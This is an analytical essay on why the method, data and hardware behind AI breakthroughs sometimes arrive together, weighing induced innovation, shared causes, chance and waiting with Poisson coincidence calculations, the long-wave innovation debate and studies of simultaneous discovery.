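# Induced innovation or chance: why the inputs to AI breakthroughs arrive together

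## The question, and four ways inputs can come to coincide

Artificial intelligence (AI) has sometimes advanced in leaps, when a learning method, a large body of data and fast enough hardware became available at about the same time. The usual example is AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an interview in which Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the image collection behind that contest, later recalled AlexNet as the moment when "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time". Her three elements were neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections), big data, and computing on graphics chips.

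Saying that the inputs to an AI breakthrough "converged" doesn't explain why they did. If a breakthrough needs a method, data and hardware at once, and any one of them can be missing for decades, should people have expected all three to become available together, or was it luck?

The inputs to an AI breakthrough may arrive together because cheap computing and heavy investment make the missing ones worth inventing. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning invention whose direction or timing responds to prices, market size or shortages. The rival explanation is that researchers in separate fields, each with their own motives, finished at around the same time by chance. A third possibility is that some outside force sped up all the inputs. A fourth is that some inputs had been available for years, so there was less of a coincidence than there seemed to be.

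### Inputs, complements and bottlenecks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute covers hardware and the software and infrastructure around it. Algorithmic advances are better methods that get more performance from the same compute or make new abilities possible. Data is the text, images and artificially generated examples a model learns from, and both its quality and quantity matter.

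Methods, data and hardware all depend on money and researchers. Money buys chips and pays the people who label images and devise methods. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out, a single frontier training run cost about $500 million in computing alone. Some economic work divides the inputs differently. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) treats computing equipment and researchers' labour as the two inputs, which jointly produce new ideas. The split into methods, data and hardware is more useful for studying coincidence because we can try to date when each arrived.

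The three inputs are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are plentiful. In *The Direction of Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969) gives the example of a hi-fi system, in which a good amplifier is wasted on a poor loudspeaker. A better amplifier would make no audible difference, because the loudspeaker is the bottleneck, the input whose shortage currently limits the result. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares the bottleneck to the weakest link in a chain. Jones's example is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

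Suppose, in the most rigid case, that a system's capability equals the lowest of its scores for method, data and hardware, and that these scores are 9, 9 and 2. Capability is then 2. Doubling the method score to 18 leaves capability at 2. Raising the hardware score from 2 to 9 multiplies capability by four and a half, even with no improvement in the method or the data.

Real inputs are less rigid, since extra data can partly make up for a weaker method. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary it is with the others. It lists human researchers, computing for experiments, computing for training and running models, and data as possible bottlenecks for AI. It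 also reports a disagreement about data. A lack of good data could limit capability, but some researchers argue that most improvements in method get more out of the same amount of data, which would keep data from ever being the bottleneck. People can therefore disagree about where the bottleneck is even while they are working on it, which complicates any theory in which the bottleneck guides what they invent.

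### Three dates

An input to a breakthrough usually has at least two dates, though histories tend to give only one. The first is when someone invents it, and the second is when it becomes cheap enough and good enough to use at the scale the job requires. The breakthrough itself adds a later date, when someone combines the input with the others.

Lasers and optical fibre show how long it can take for an invention to become useful. Both existed by the early 1960s, according to Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, and together they would transform the telephone network. But early fibre could not carry telephone traffic, and without usable fibre the laser was of no particular use for telephone transmission. Lawyers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, at first saw no point in patenting the laser. AT&T began field trials of fibre in the mid-1970s, and the first transatlantic fibre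 cable went into service in 1988. It could carry 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best cable of 1966. The invention dates alone would suggest that everything was in place by the early 1960s, and would leave the long delay unexplained.

For computing hardware, the date of affordability probably matters most. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate the stock of computing power in the United States over several decades and find that it grew almost entirely because the price of calculating speed fell, while spending changed much less. So when someone writes that the hardware for a breakthrough had "arrived", they may well mean that its price had fallen past some threshold, without any new machine. That threshold depends on the buyer, since a laboratory with a hundred times the budget can afford the same calculation years earlier. Investment can therefore move the date of affordability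 without anyone inventing anything.

### Four explanations

**Chance alignment** means that inputs arrive close together although nothing links their timing. Each input has causes, but they are separate from the causes of the others.

Under a **shared cause**, a background force such as a funding boom speeds up several inputs without any of them prompting another. If the same boom pays for a new dataset and a new chip, their makers might finish in the same year without ever having heard of each other.

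**Inducement** is a direct link, in which the abundance or scarcity of one input gives people a reason to produce another. In Rosenberg's general version, an important effect of one invention is to raise demand for its complement. In his example, the price of electric power fell after the dynamo appeared in the early 1880s, which led people to search for ways to use it. Electrochemical plants, which made aluminium and other products, sprang up almost at once, but the electric motor took much longer. Inducement therefore implies that one input follows another, but not necessarily soon after.

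The last explanation, **waiting**, removes much of the puzzle because it doesn't require the inputs to be invented at the same time. An input can exist for years but stay unused or weak until its complements arrive, so the leap happens when the final input becomes available. If the method dates from year 0, the data from year 20 and the hardware from year 25, the leap comes in year 25 or soon after. People who live through it will feel that everything came together at once, even though the method and the data already existed.

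The first three can be told apart using a principle from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. He held that when two kinds of event occur together more often than independent events would, or P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), either one causes the other or some third thing causes both. Inducement is the first case and a shared cause is the second. Chance alignment means that the inputs arrive together no more often than independent events would.

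Reichenbach's example was a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version in which the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. But once we know whether the food was bad, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

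That last property gives a test, at least in principle. Among years with equal funding, the arrival of a big dataset should still help predict whether a better chip will follow if datasets induce chips, but not if a funding boom is the only reason they arrive together.

With the same numbers, the probability of bad food on a night when both actors are ill is about 88%, so roughly one double illness in eight is bad luck. Similarly, an explanation that holds for AI's leaps in general can still be wrong about a single case, including the most famous one.

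Rising trends call for even more caution. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so years that are high for one tend to be high for the other, though nobody thinks the two are connected. The example comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it as an apparent exception to Reichenbach's principle. AI's inputs are also rising together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth at about fivefold a year for the computing behind the largest models, two and a half times for training datasets and two to six times for the efficiency of methods. Their shared growth is almost no evidence of a link. The timing of particular arrivals could be evidence, and so could a sudden change in one input followed by a change in another.

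The table sets out what one would expect to find under each explanation.

| Explanation | Order of arrival | Gaps between arrivals | Inventors' stated motives | If one input suddenly becomes cheap or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alignment | Any | Mostly long; short only by luck | Goals unrelated to the other inputs | Work on the others carries on unchanged |
| Shared cause | Any, once the common force is under way | Short while the force lasts | The common force, such as a grant programme or a growing market | Work on the others carries on, unless the force itself changes |
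| Inducement | The prompting input or shortage first, the response after it | At least as long as the work takes; shorter where demand is strong | The other input itself, because it is cheap or because it is lacking | Cheapness draws effort into complements; scarcity draws effort into relieving or avoiding the shortage |
| Waiting | Some inputs long before the last | Long between inventions; short between the last arrival and the leap | Often some other use altogether | When the missing input gets cheap, a quick leap from old parts; when it gets scarce, more waiting |

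Some columns are more trustworthy than others. Order is weak evidence, because one input has to come first even when the dates are unrelated. Motives are better evidence, but inventors describe them after the fact, and an invention's later uses may have little to do with why it was made. Rosenberg points out that the steam engine began as a device for pumping water out of mines and was long regarded as only that. The last column is closest to an experiment, provided that the change in price or supply came from outside the research in question.

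Claims of inducement also need to be more specific than they often are. They have to name the input that prompted the work and the input developed in response. Firms always want to cut costs, so that incentive can't explain why one invention came before another, or why it came when it did. Rosenberg criticized economic accounts of invention on these grounds in 1969. He looked instead for specific imbalances, such as faster cars creating an urgent need for better brakes. By that standard, "there was a lot of money in AI" is at most a shared cause.

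Different explanations can apply to different parts of the same breakthrough. A method might exist for decades before a boom in another industry makes hardware cheap, and the cheap hardware might then induce someone to collect the data.

### Why the answer matters

Inputs can accumulate into an overhang, a stock that could raise capability quickly once the missing input arrives. In the toy calculation, the method and the data at 9 are the overhang, and hardware is the missing input. In the best-known version, hardware is the overhang and software is missing. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which people could divert large quantities of existing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as someone wrote the software. The first such system would then soon have many copies, and its arrival would have a larger effect. In the opposite case, the software is ready while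 the hardware is still expensive, and the first powerful systems stay rare.

Writers use the word loosely. A short online post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, reports that researchers mean several different things by it, and offers as the best candidate the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. It rejects the idea that an overhang exists whenever the world has enough hardware for human-level AI, because with good enough methods very little hardware would do. The objection reaches further than hardware. Nobody can say how large a stock of waiting inputs is without some view of how good the missing one will be. ("Capability overhang", in OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), is a separate idea: the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people actually get from them.)

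How often we should expect leaps, and how large they would be, depends on which explanation is right. If the inputs to past leaps came together by chance, those leaps are a poor basis for predicting another, and a long gap would not be surprising. If the leaps were induced, a steep fall in the price of one input is a reason to expect the others to catch up. Induced leaps are larger when people are slow to relieve bottlenecks, because one input gets far ahead and the rest catch up in a burst, instead of all staying roughly in balance. If the inputs have a shared cause, leaps should cluster for as long as the investment lasts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to bring in revenue.

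Waiting allows large leaps with little warning, because an idle input is easy to overlook. Rosenberg mentions an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that did not discuss fibre optics, though the transatlantic fibre cable came only seven years later.

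## How often unrelated inputs would line up by chance

Before looking for what brought a breakthrough's inputs together, it helps to know how often they would coincide by chance. The simplest model of chance arrivals is the Poisson process, in which events happen at a steady average rate, λ (lambda), and no event makes another more or less likely. If important new datasets appear at λ = 0.1 a year, the chance of one in any given year is about 10%, whether the last one came out a year ago or thirty years ago. Random events cluster more than most people expect. These datasets would average one per decade, but 37% of decades would have none and 26% would have two or more.

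### The coincidence formula

Suppose a field needs a method, a dataset and a piece of hardware, and each arrives by its own Poisson process at the same rate λ. Count them as arriving together if all three fall within w years. Take the cases in which the method comes first. Methods arrive at λ a year. In the w years after each one, the average number of new datasets is λw, and so is the average number of new pieces of hardware. Coincidences that begin with a method therefore happen λ × λw × λw = w²λ³ times a year. The dataset or the hardware could just as easily have come first, so the total is 3w²λ³. For k inputs, the same reasoning gives an expected rate of

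k · w^(k−1) · λ^k

a year. With three inputs, one breakthrough per decade in each and a two-year window, that is 3 × 2² × 0.1³ = 0.012 a year, or once in about 83 years.

Physicists ran into this problem with Geiger counters, which sometimes fire at the same time even though different particles set them off. *On random n-fold coincidences*, a 1970 note on the problem, credits earlier treatments to Jánossy and Schrödinger.

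The formula counts sets of inputs, so one method, one chip and two datasets in the same window count as two sets. Counting each opening breakthrough only once lowers the rate to about 0.0099 a year, or roughly once a century. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about λ and w. The table uses the uncorrected formula to give the average number of years between chance coincidences of three inputs.

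| Each input has a breakthrough | All within 1 year | All within 2 years | All within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 years | 2,667 | 667 | 107 |
| Every 10 years | 333 | 83 | 13 |
| Every 5 years | 42 | 10 | Under 2 |

How often to expect a chance convergence depends on how many methods and datasets a historian counts. It would be very surprising if only the greatest ones count (the top row), but common if every influential one does (nearer the bottom). The length of the time window matters almost as much, and people tend to choose it after they have seen the dates.

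Chance convergences are also more common across many fields than in any one. If twenty technologies each needed three inputs that lined up by chance about once every 83 years, this would happen in one of them about every four years. Historians would focus on that field, and its convergence would look remarkable to anyone who ignored the other nineteen.

### What a boom does to the odds

Now add a shared cause. Suppose that funding comes and goes in long phases, so that all three inputs spend half their time at a rate of 0.02 a year and half at 0.18. The average is still 0.1, and within each phase the inputs remain independent. But the formula cubes the rate, so the good times add far more coincidences than the bad times take away. In the lean phase, coincidences happen about 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. In the boom they happen 0.07 times a year, or once in about 14. The overall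 average is 0.035 a year, or once in about 29 years. (This assumes that the phases last much longer than two years, so that few windows straddle a change.)

The boom has nearly tripled the number of coincidences, even though no dataset has prompted anyone to build a chip. A researcher who found three times as many convergences as the steady model predicts would therefore be wrong to conclude that the inputs had induced one another, because a boom can produce the same clustering without inducement.

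Yu and Fessler (2002) model the count at each of two particle detectors as the sum of its own stream of events and a stream common to both. The coincidences are purely accidental only if the common stream has a rate of zero. A funding boom connects inputs more loosely, because it raises the odds of both a chip and a dataset without delivering them at the same instant.

Booms make even a single input's count vary more from decade to decade than a steady rate would. In a Poisson process the variance of a count equals its mean, so at a steady 0.1 a year the number of datasets per decade has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If each decade falls entirely within either the boom or the lean phase, the mean is still 1 but the variance rises to 1.64. Statisticians call this excess overdispersion. It indicates that the rate varied or that some events set off others, but it doesn't distinguish between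 the two.

### Chance also produces old inputs

The calculations so far require the inputs to be recent. Most inputs remain usable, though some datasets go stale, so suppose that each one stays available after it arrives. Start with none of the three, and let each arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. The combined rate is then 0.3 a year, so the first takes 3.3 years to arrive on average. The second takes an average of 5 more years and the third another 10, for a total of 18.3 years. By then the oldest input has been available for an average of 15 years.

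A field that starts from nothing gets its first full set of inputs after about 18 years, compared with 83 years under the formula for fresh inputs. The inputs all arrive within two years of each other in only about 3% of these sets. In 60% of them, the oldest input is more than a decade older than the newest.

Chance alone could therefore easily produce a breakthrough that joins a fifteen-year-old method to brand-new hardware. Such a breakthrough may also have been induced, if the method gave someone a reason to build the hardware, but the difference in age doesn't show that. The ages of the algorithms and datasets behind AI's milestones aren't evidence until they are compared with this baseline.

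### Do major innovations cluster?

Economists have argued over the real-world version of this question for decades. In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter proposed that radical innovations drive waves of growth lasting around fifty years. Innovations would presumably have to cluster to show up in the output of whole economies. Simon Kuznets objected in 1940 that nobody had shown that they did, according to Kleinknecht's *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987). In *Technological innovation and long waves* (2009), Rosenberg asks more generally whether the long swings in economic growth are anything more than a sum of random events.

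Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, doubts that Schumpeter made the claim that later researchers tested. Schumpeter expected a radical innovation to attract imitators and improvements. Later researchers instead counted unrelated radical innovations, which could arrive entirely at random even if he was right.

Gerhard Mensch argued in 1975 that depressions trigger the bunching. In good times firms can rely on existing products and avoid risky new ones, but when profits fall they run out of alternatives. In *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935*, Mensch (1980) blames stagnation on an excess of innovations that rationalize production over those that expand it, and argues that stagnation then prepares the economy for a new spurt of basic innovations. Such a depression would be a shared cause, since it pushes firms in many industries to innovate at the same time.

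Mensch counted basic innovations by decade from 1740 to 1960, dating each from its first production or sale. Goldstein (1988) reports in *Long Wave Debate 3* that the counts rose before 1787 and again around 1815–27, 1871–85 and 1926–38, with long periods of few innovations in between. Mensch applied a runs test, which checks whether high and low counts come in longer strings than independent draws would produce. But a rising trend would also produce long strings, with low counts early and high ones late. Mensch found that inventions were spread more randomly than innovations. If so, economic conditions had more effect on when firms used ideas than on when people had them.

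Mensch's list was the weak point. He had taken forty-one inventions from a list of sixty-one compiled by other researchers, and Silverberg notes that those researchers never meant their list to be a representative sample. In 1981 John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete re-examined the same innovations, settled their own disagreements about the dates, and no longer found the bunching in depressions. Some innovations did bunch in the 1930s, but most of those came during the recovery. Contrary to what Mensch had thought, firms did not seem to bring inventions to market any faster in a slump.

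Another critic, Edwin Mansfield, dated the diesel locomotive to 1913, while Mensch dated it to 1934. Mansfield also pointed out that Mensch's list of basic innovations included the zip fastener but left out the electronic computer. A test that depends on a two-year window is unreliable if experts can disagree by twenty-one years about the date of a single innovation.

J. J. van Duijn tried a longer list of eighty innovations. Goldstein gives the counts for part of it: 5 in the recession years 1921–29, 11 in the depression of 1930–37, 15 in the recovery of 1938–48 and 9 in the prosperous years 1949–57. The recovery, which van Duijn emphasized, lasted eleven years and the depression eight, so both averaged about 1.4 innovations a year. The whole pattern could easily be luck. If innovations arrived at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), forty of them would be spread at least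 this unevenly over the four periods more than a quarter of the time.

To rely less on any one compiler, Kleinknecht pooled van Duijn's list of innovations, Mensch's list with corrections from Clark, Freeman and Soete, and a list by Haustein and Neuwirth. The pooled list had 311 cases. An innovation on all three lists counted three times, because Kleinknecht took agreement among compilers as a sign of importance. Kleinknecht then took the periods of fast and slow economic growth, shifted their dates back twelve years, and used a t-test to check whether the average number of innovations differed between neighbouring periods by more than sampling noise would explain.

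There were no visible waves of innovation before the mid-nineteenth century. After 1861, the differences in innovation rates between periods were statistically significant, and lags of ten or fifteen years gave much the same result. On Haustein and Neuwirth's list alone, the rate was 0.86 innovations a year in 1861–81, 1.76 in 1881–1901, 0.81 in 1901–27 and 1.44 in 1927–62. A separate collection of British "breakthrough" patents showed a similar though somewhat weaker pattern for products, but not for production processes.

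Even if these waves are real, they would only slightly increase the number of coincidences described at the start of this section. A rate that alternates between one level and double that level, for equal lengths of time, produces only a third more triple coincidences than a steady rate with the same average. The boom in the earlier example had a much larger effect because it was nine times as productive as the lean phase. To explain a marked excess of convergences in AI, a shared cause would have to be much stronger than anything in Kleinknecht's data.

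The waves may not be real. Solomos Solomou concluded in 1986 that the lists were consistent with random shocks, and Kleinknecht replied that Solomou had tested van Duijn's broad waves against the dates of Mensch's narrow clusters. Silverberg thinks both used the wrong kind of test. Their tests assume a normal distribution, whereas innovations that don't cluster would follow a Poisson process. The lists also show a rising trend of 0.5% to 1% a year, which the tests need to allow for. Dividing history according to lagged long waves can also pick out periods when the number of innovations was high or low by chance.

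Kleinknecht's weighting can also make random counts look heavily clustered. If a Poisson count has a mean and variance of 2, counting every innovation three times raises the mean to 6 and the variance to 18. The weighting alone makes the variance three times the mean, when the two are equal in a Poisson count.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) started again with Poisson regression, which estimates how the rate of a Poisson process changes over time. They merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. The merged series covers the 213 years from 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight innovations a year. They compared a plain Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the rate also varies at random.

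The negative binomial model, with a curved trend, fitted significantly better, so innovations do bunch more than we would expect from a trend and a simple Poisson process. But their tests showed no sign that the bunches recur at regular intervals or that one bunch tends to bring on more innovation afterwards. An earlier version of their paper concluded that the data supported only overdispersion, the weakest of its several definitions of clustering.

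I think this is the most careful of these studies. It found no tendency for years with many innovations to follow one another, although long booms and innovations that set off other innovations should both have produced one. But lists like these mix unrelated inventions, such as steamships and zip fasteners, so a strong link between two complementary electrical inventions could easily not show up in the total. The negative result is therefore only weak evidence against inducement within a single field.

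De Groot and Franses (2005) reached a very different conclusion from the same data in *Cycles in basic innovations*. They tried cycle lengths from 1 to 66 years, kept the five that fitted best (5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years) and reported compelling evidence of cycles. I don't find it compelling, because some of the 66 lengths will fit well by luck, and the 13-year and 34-year cycles weren't statistically significant even without a correction for the search. They also used a plain Poisson model, which makes results look too certain when the data are overdispersed. The relation to the economy even reversed, with innovation low at the bottom of the long economic wave before 1850 and high there after 1883.

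Larger samples haven't ended the argument. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Long Waves*, treats a 2005 study by Metz as confirmation of Mensch. The study covered more than 15,000 innovations and found peaks in 1840, 1890, 1935 and 1986. Despite the large sample, that leaves only four peaks to test for a pattern.

Waves in the economy don't require waves of innovation. Silverberg describes a model, built with Lehnert, in which innovations arrive at a constant Poisson rate and then spread slowly as firms invest in them. The simulated economy produces irregular long swings, many lasting 40 to 60 years. Silverberg and Lehnert also found that innovation was an excellent predictor of productivity growth, but only 20 to 30 years later. The economy has no influence on innovation in their model because they assumed a constant rate, so this lack of influence is not evidence against Mensch.

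The evidence for clustering is stronger when the innovations are related. In *A Schumpeterian Renaissance?* (2003), Freeman, who had been among the critics of Mensch's list, treats clustering as well established, citing studies of individual industries. *Creative Destruction through Innovation Bursts* (Berlingieri, De Ridder and colleagues, 2025) finds that individual French manufacturers often add several products in quick succession, and that 5% of firms account for over 76% of product creation. Products from one firm share a budget and management, so their launch dates are unlikely to be independent.

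### How much a few cases can settle

Economists have two centuries of data on hundreds of innovations and still disagree about whether the data show any pattern beyond overdispersion. AI has only a handful of well-known convergences. Over twenty years, the steady model with its two-year window predicts an average of 0.24 convergences, and a boom lasting the whole time predicts 1.4. Both figures are calculated without any inducement. Seeing one convergence would favour the boom, but it would hardly rule out luck.

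To detect inducement, we would have to look at order, time lags and responses to shocks, and AI has too few cases for any of these. For example, inducement might predict that cheap hardware comes before the large dataset that exploits it. If the two are unrelated and equally frequent, each case has a 50% chance of fitting that prediction. All five cases out of five would fit by luck about 3% of the time, which meets the usual 5% standard, but the chance of at least four fitting is 19%. If inducement is real and produces the predicted order in 70% of cases, all five would fit only 17% of the time, so the test would usually miss it.

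Lags and shocks are more informative in principle because they show how one input affects the rate of another. Under the chance model, a sudden fall in the price of chips does not change the rate of new datasets. Suppose instead that inducement doubles the rate, from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, for the next five years. The probability of at least one major dataset in those five years rises from 39% to 63%, so a dataset that appears in that period is only 1.6 times as likely under inducement as under chance. Reaching odds of twenty to one in favor of inducement would take seven such successes in a row, and even if the doubling were real, a run of seven would happen only 4% of the time.

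These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, but one AI breakthrough often supplies the method or hardware for the next.

Counting smaller events, such as every new chip or published dataset, would provide far more cases, but many would be follow-ups to the big ones. Economists have made this mistake with patents. Freeman describes how clusters of patents that followed heavy investment in an industry seemed to prove that demand had prompted the inventions, until critics argued that most were improvements made as the original innovation spread.

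## What studies of simultaneous invention show

AI has had too few convergences for their dates alone to settle much, but there are many more recorded cases of simultaneous invention. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each worked out evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time. Sociologists call a discovery that two or more people make independently a multiple, and one that a single person or team makes a singleton. Multiples seem to show that inventions come when conditions are right, which might suggest that the inputs to an AI breakthrough arrived together for the same reason.

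### The claim that inventions are inevitable

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked "Are inventions inevitable?" in the title of a 1922 paper, and supported the idea with a list of nearly 150 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. The sociologist Robert Merton returned to the question in 1961 with 264 cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he gives two conditions that make a discovery "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and a fair number of investigators must have turned to the problem, because society needs a solution or because their science has led them to it.

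Demand can draw scientists to a problem without supplying the knowledge and measurements they need to solve it. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, gives the example of finding longitude at sea. In the seventeenth century, the pressing need for a solution drew scientists to study the motion of the Moon. But Newton's lunar theory depended on the mechanics of the *Principia*, and the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited what he could do with it.

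Merton argued in a 1961 paper that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that singletons were the cases needing special explanation. One explanation is that scientists usually stop working on a problem when they read that someone else has solved it, so a singleton may hide several people who would have solved the problem a little later. That makes Merton's strong claim nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any singleton as a multiple that publication cut short.

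By 1963 Merton was more careful. The historical record names the people who solved a problem but usually leaves out those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders avoided duplication by paying only one team per problem, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

An informal experiment shows how much depends on the prerequisites. Simonton, in *Creativity in Science*, recounts how the cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon described some data to applied mathematicians at eight separate lunches. The data followed one kind of curve at small values and another at large values, and Simon asked for a single formula to cover both. Within minutes, five of the eight found the formula for the radiation of a hot body that had earned Max Planck a Nobel Prize. But Simon had given them clean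 data and a precise question, and physicists in the 1890s lacked at least one of these for much of the decade.

### The reply from chance

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance would produce a list much like Merton's. Price imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching up to grab one at random. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. If each findable discovery attracts μ successful attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, the probability that exactly n people make it follows the Poisson distribution:

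P(n) = e^(−μ) · μⁿ / n!

With a mean of 1, singletons make up 37% of the findable discoveries and multiples make up 26%. The other 37% are never made, so singletons are 58% of the discoveries that are made. The table compares Merton's list with the prediction for 1,000 findable discoveries.

| Times made | Merton's list | Predicted with a mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Not collected | 368 |
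| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | Under 1 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the same distribution to several lists of multiples in the late 1970s. His own collection of 579 multiples gave a mean of about 0.8 discoveries per findable discovery, and the older lists gave means somewhat above 1. At a mean of 0.8, 45% of findable discoveries are never made, and 65% of those that are made are made only once.

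Simonton regards chance as incompatible with the view that society makes discoveries inevitable. Price's model counts against inevitability, since more than a third of the apples, which represent potential discoveries, are never picked. It explains much less about timing, because all the apples are within reach from the start. The model assumes that the prerequisites for each discovery already exist and explains only how many people make it.

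The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that the attempts are not independent. People who hear of a discovery are discouraged from repeating it, so each success should make another less likely. They found that a model that included this effect described the historical record better. The dispute is hard to settle from lists of multiples, because in computer simulations the chance model produces the same distribution of doubles, triples and so on with or without such communication. The two versions differ in how many discoveries nobody makes, so the 37% depends on one model's assumptions and no list of multiples can confirm it.

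The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem for Price's model, which predicts less than one discovery made six or more times, while Merton had eleven. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of heavily repeated discoveries in four collections, including Merton's and Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples. Kolata (2006), in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, describes an extreme case in which a researcher named Vohra and co-authors showed how a random investor could outperform professional stock pickers, then learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s. With a mean of 1, Price's model predicts that many repeats for roughly one findable discovery in 50 trillion.

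The most likely explanation is that some discoveries are much easier to make than others. A mix of popular and obscure problems produces a long tail even when every attempt is independent.

The four collections contain only multiples, so they can't show what proportion of breakthroughs were singletons. They therefore don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that Merton's core claim still holds and that breakthroughs are generally multiples. If popularity varies as much as the long tail suggests, many findable discoveries probably have only a small chance of being made at all.

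Their own collection also relies on a questionable measure, the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it drew on. They counted highly disruptive papers as siblings if the papers had the same most-cited reference. Other researchers argue that the index is unreliable for detecting simultaneous discoveries, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*. The index's definition suggests a reason. If a paper cites a rival's paper on the same discovery, every later paper that cites both lowers the first paper's score, as if it had built on the rival's work.

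Independence is hard to establish even in famous cases. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent proposal of the double helix, but James Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs before he and Francis Crick built their model. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), Kim, Kojaku and Ahn looked for physics papers that had nearly the same influence on later work. Such a match doesn't establish independence, because two papers can share that influence even if one team knew of the other's results.

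### Counts that include the singletons

To measure how often people independently make the same discovery, a study must look at a whole population of discoveries, including those made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together several studies that attempt this.

Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Of these, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hagstrom had to rely on the scientists' own judgement of whether a rival's result was the same.

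Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from the Protein Data Bank. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally submit each finished model to the bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same or a closely related protein without relying on what either later published. They found that 2.9% of proteins involved a multiple between 1999 and 2017. This is the most convincing count, although the field is unusual because everyone can see which proteins remain unsolved.

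Painter and colleagues listed the technical words in evolutionary medicine papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new words that appeared between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in a later year. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible. The words mostly mark ideas borrowed from other fields, so introducing the same word is a looser standard than making the same discovery.

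Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs that later authors often cite together inside the same parentheses. He found 10,927 pairs, so at most 0.08% of the papers belong to one. But to qualify, each paper needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full. The rate among papers that could have qualified would be about 0.75% if they made up a tenth of the database, and about 7.5% if they made up a hundredth. Clancy suggests the true rate is well below 3%, but that requires considerably more than 2.5% of papers to have qualified.

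The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the years when the disputed ones were probably filed, which gives a rate of about 0.02%. This rate must leave out many duplicates, since inventors who gave up after learning of a rival never reached an interference.

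These rates are far below what Price's model implies. In that Poisson model, the proportion of multiples among discoveries made at least once is 1 − μ/(e^μ − 1), where μ is the mean number of discoverers per potential discovery. The proportion is 42% when μ is 1, and Hill and Stein's 2.9% requires a μ of about 0.06. The comparison is rough, because Hill and Stein counted only work that overlapped in time, while Merton's list includes rediscoveries years later. Still, a typical result seems to have far fewer independent discoverers than the famous ones on Merton's list.

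### Would someone else have found it?

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what happens when a scientist drops an idea. Suppose a project takes a year and has a 2–3% chance that someone else publishes first. If that annual chance stays the same after the scientist drops the idea, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the 2–3% covers a two-year project, the probability rises to 74–82%.

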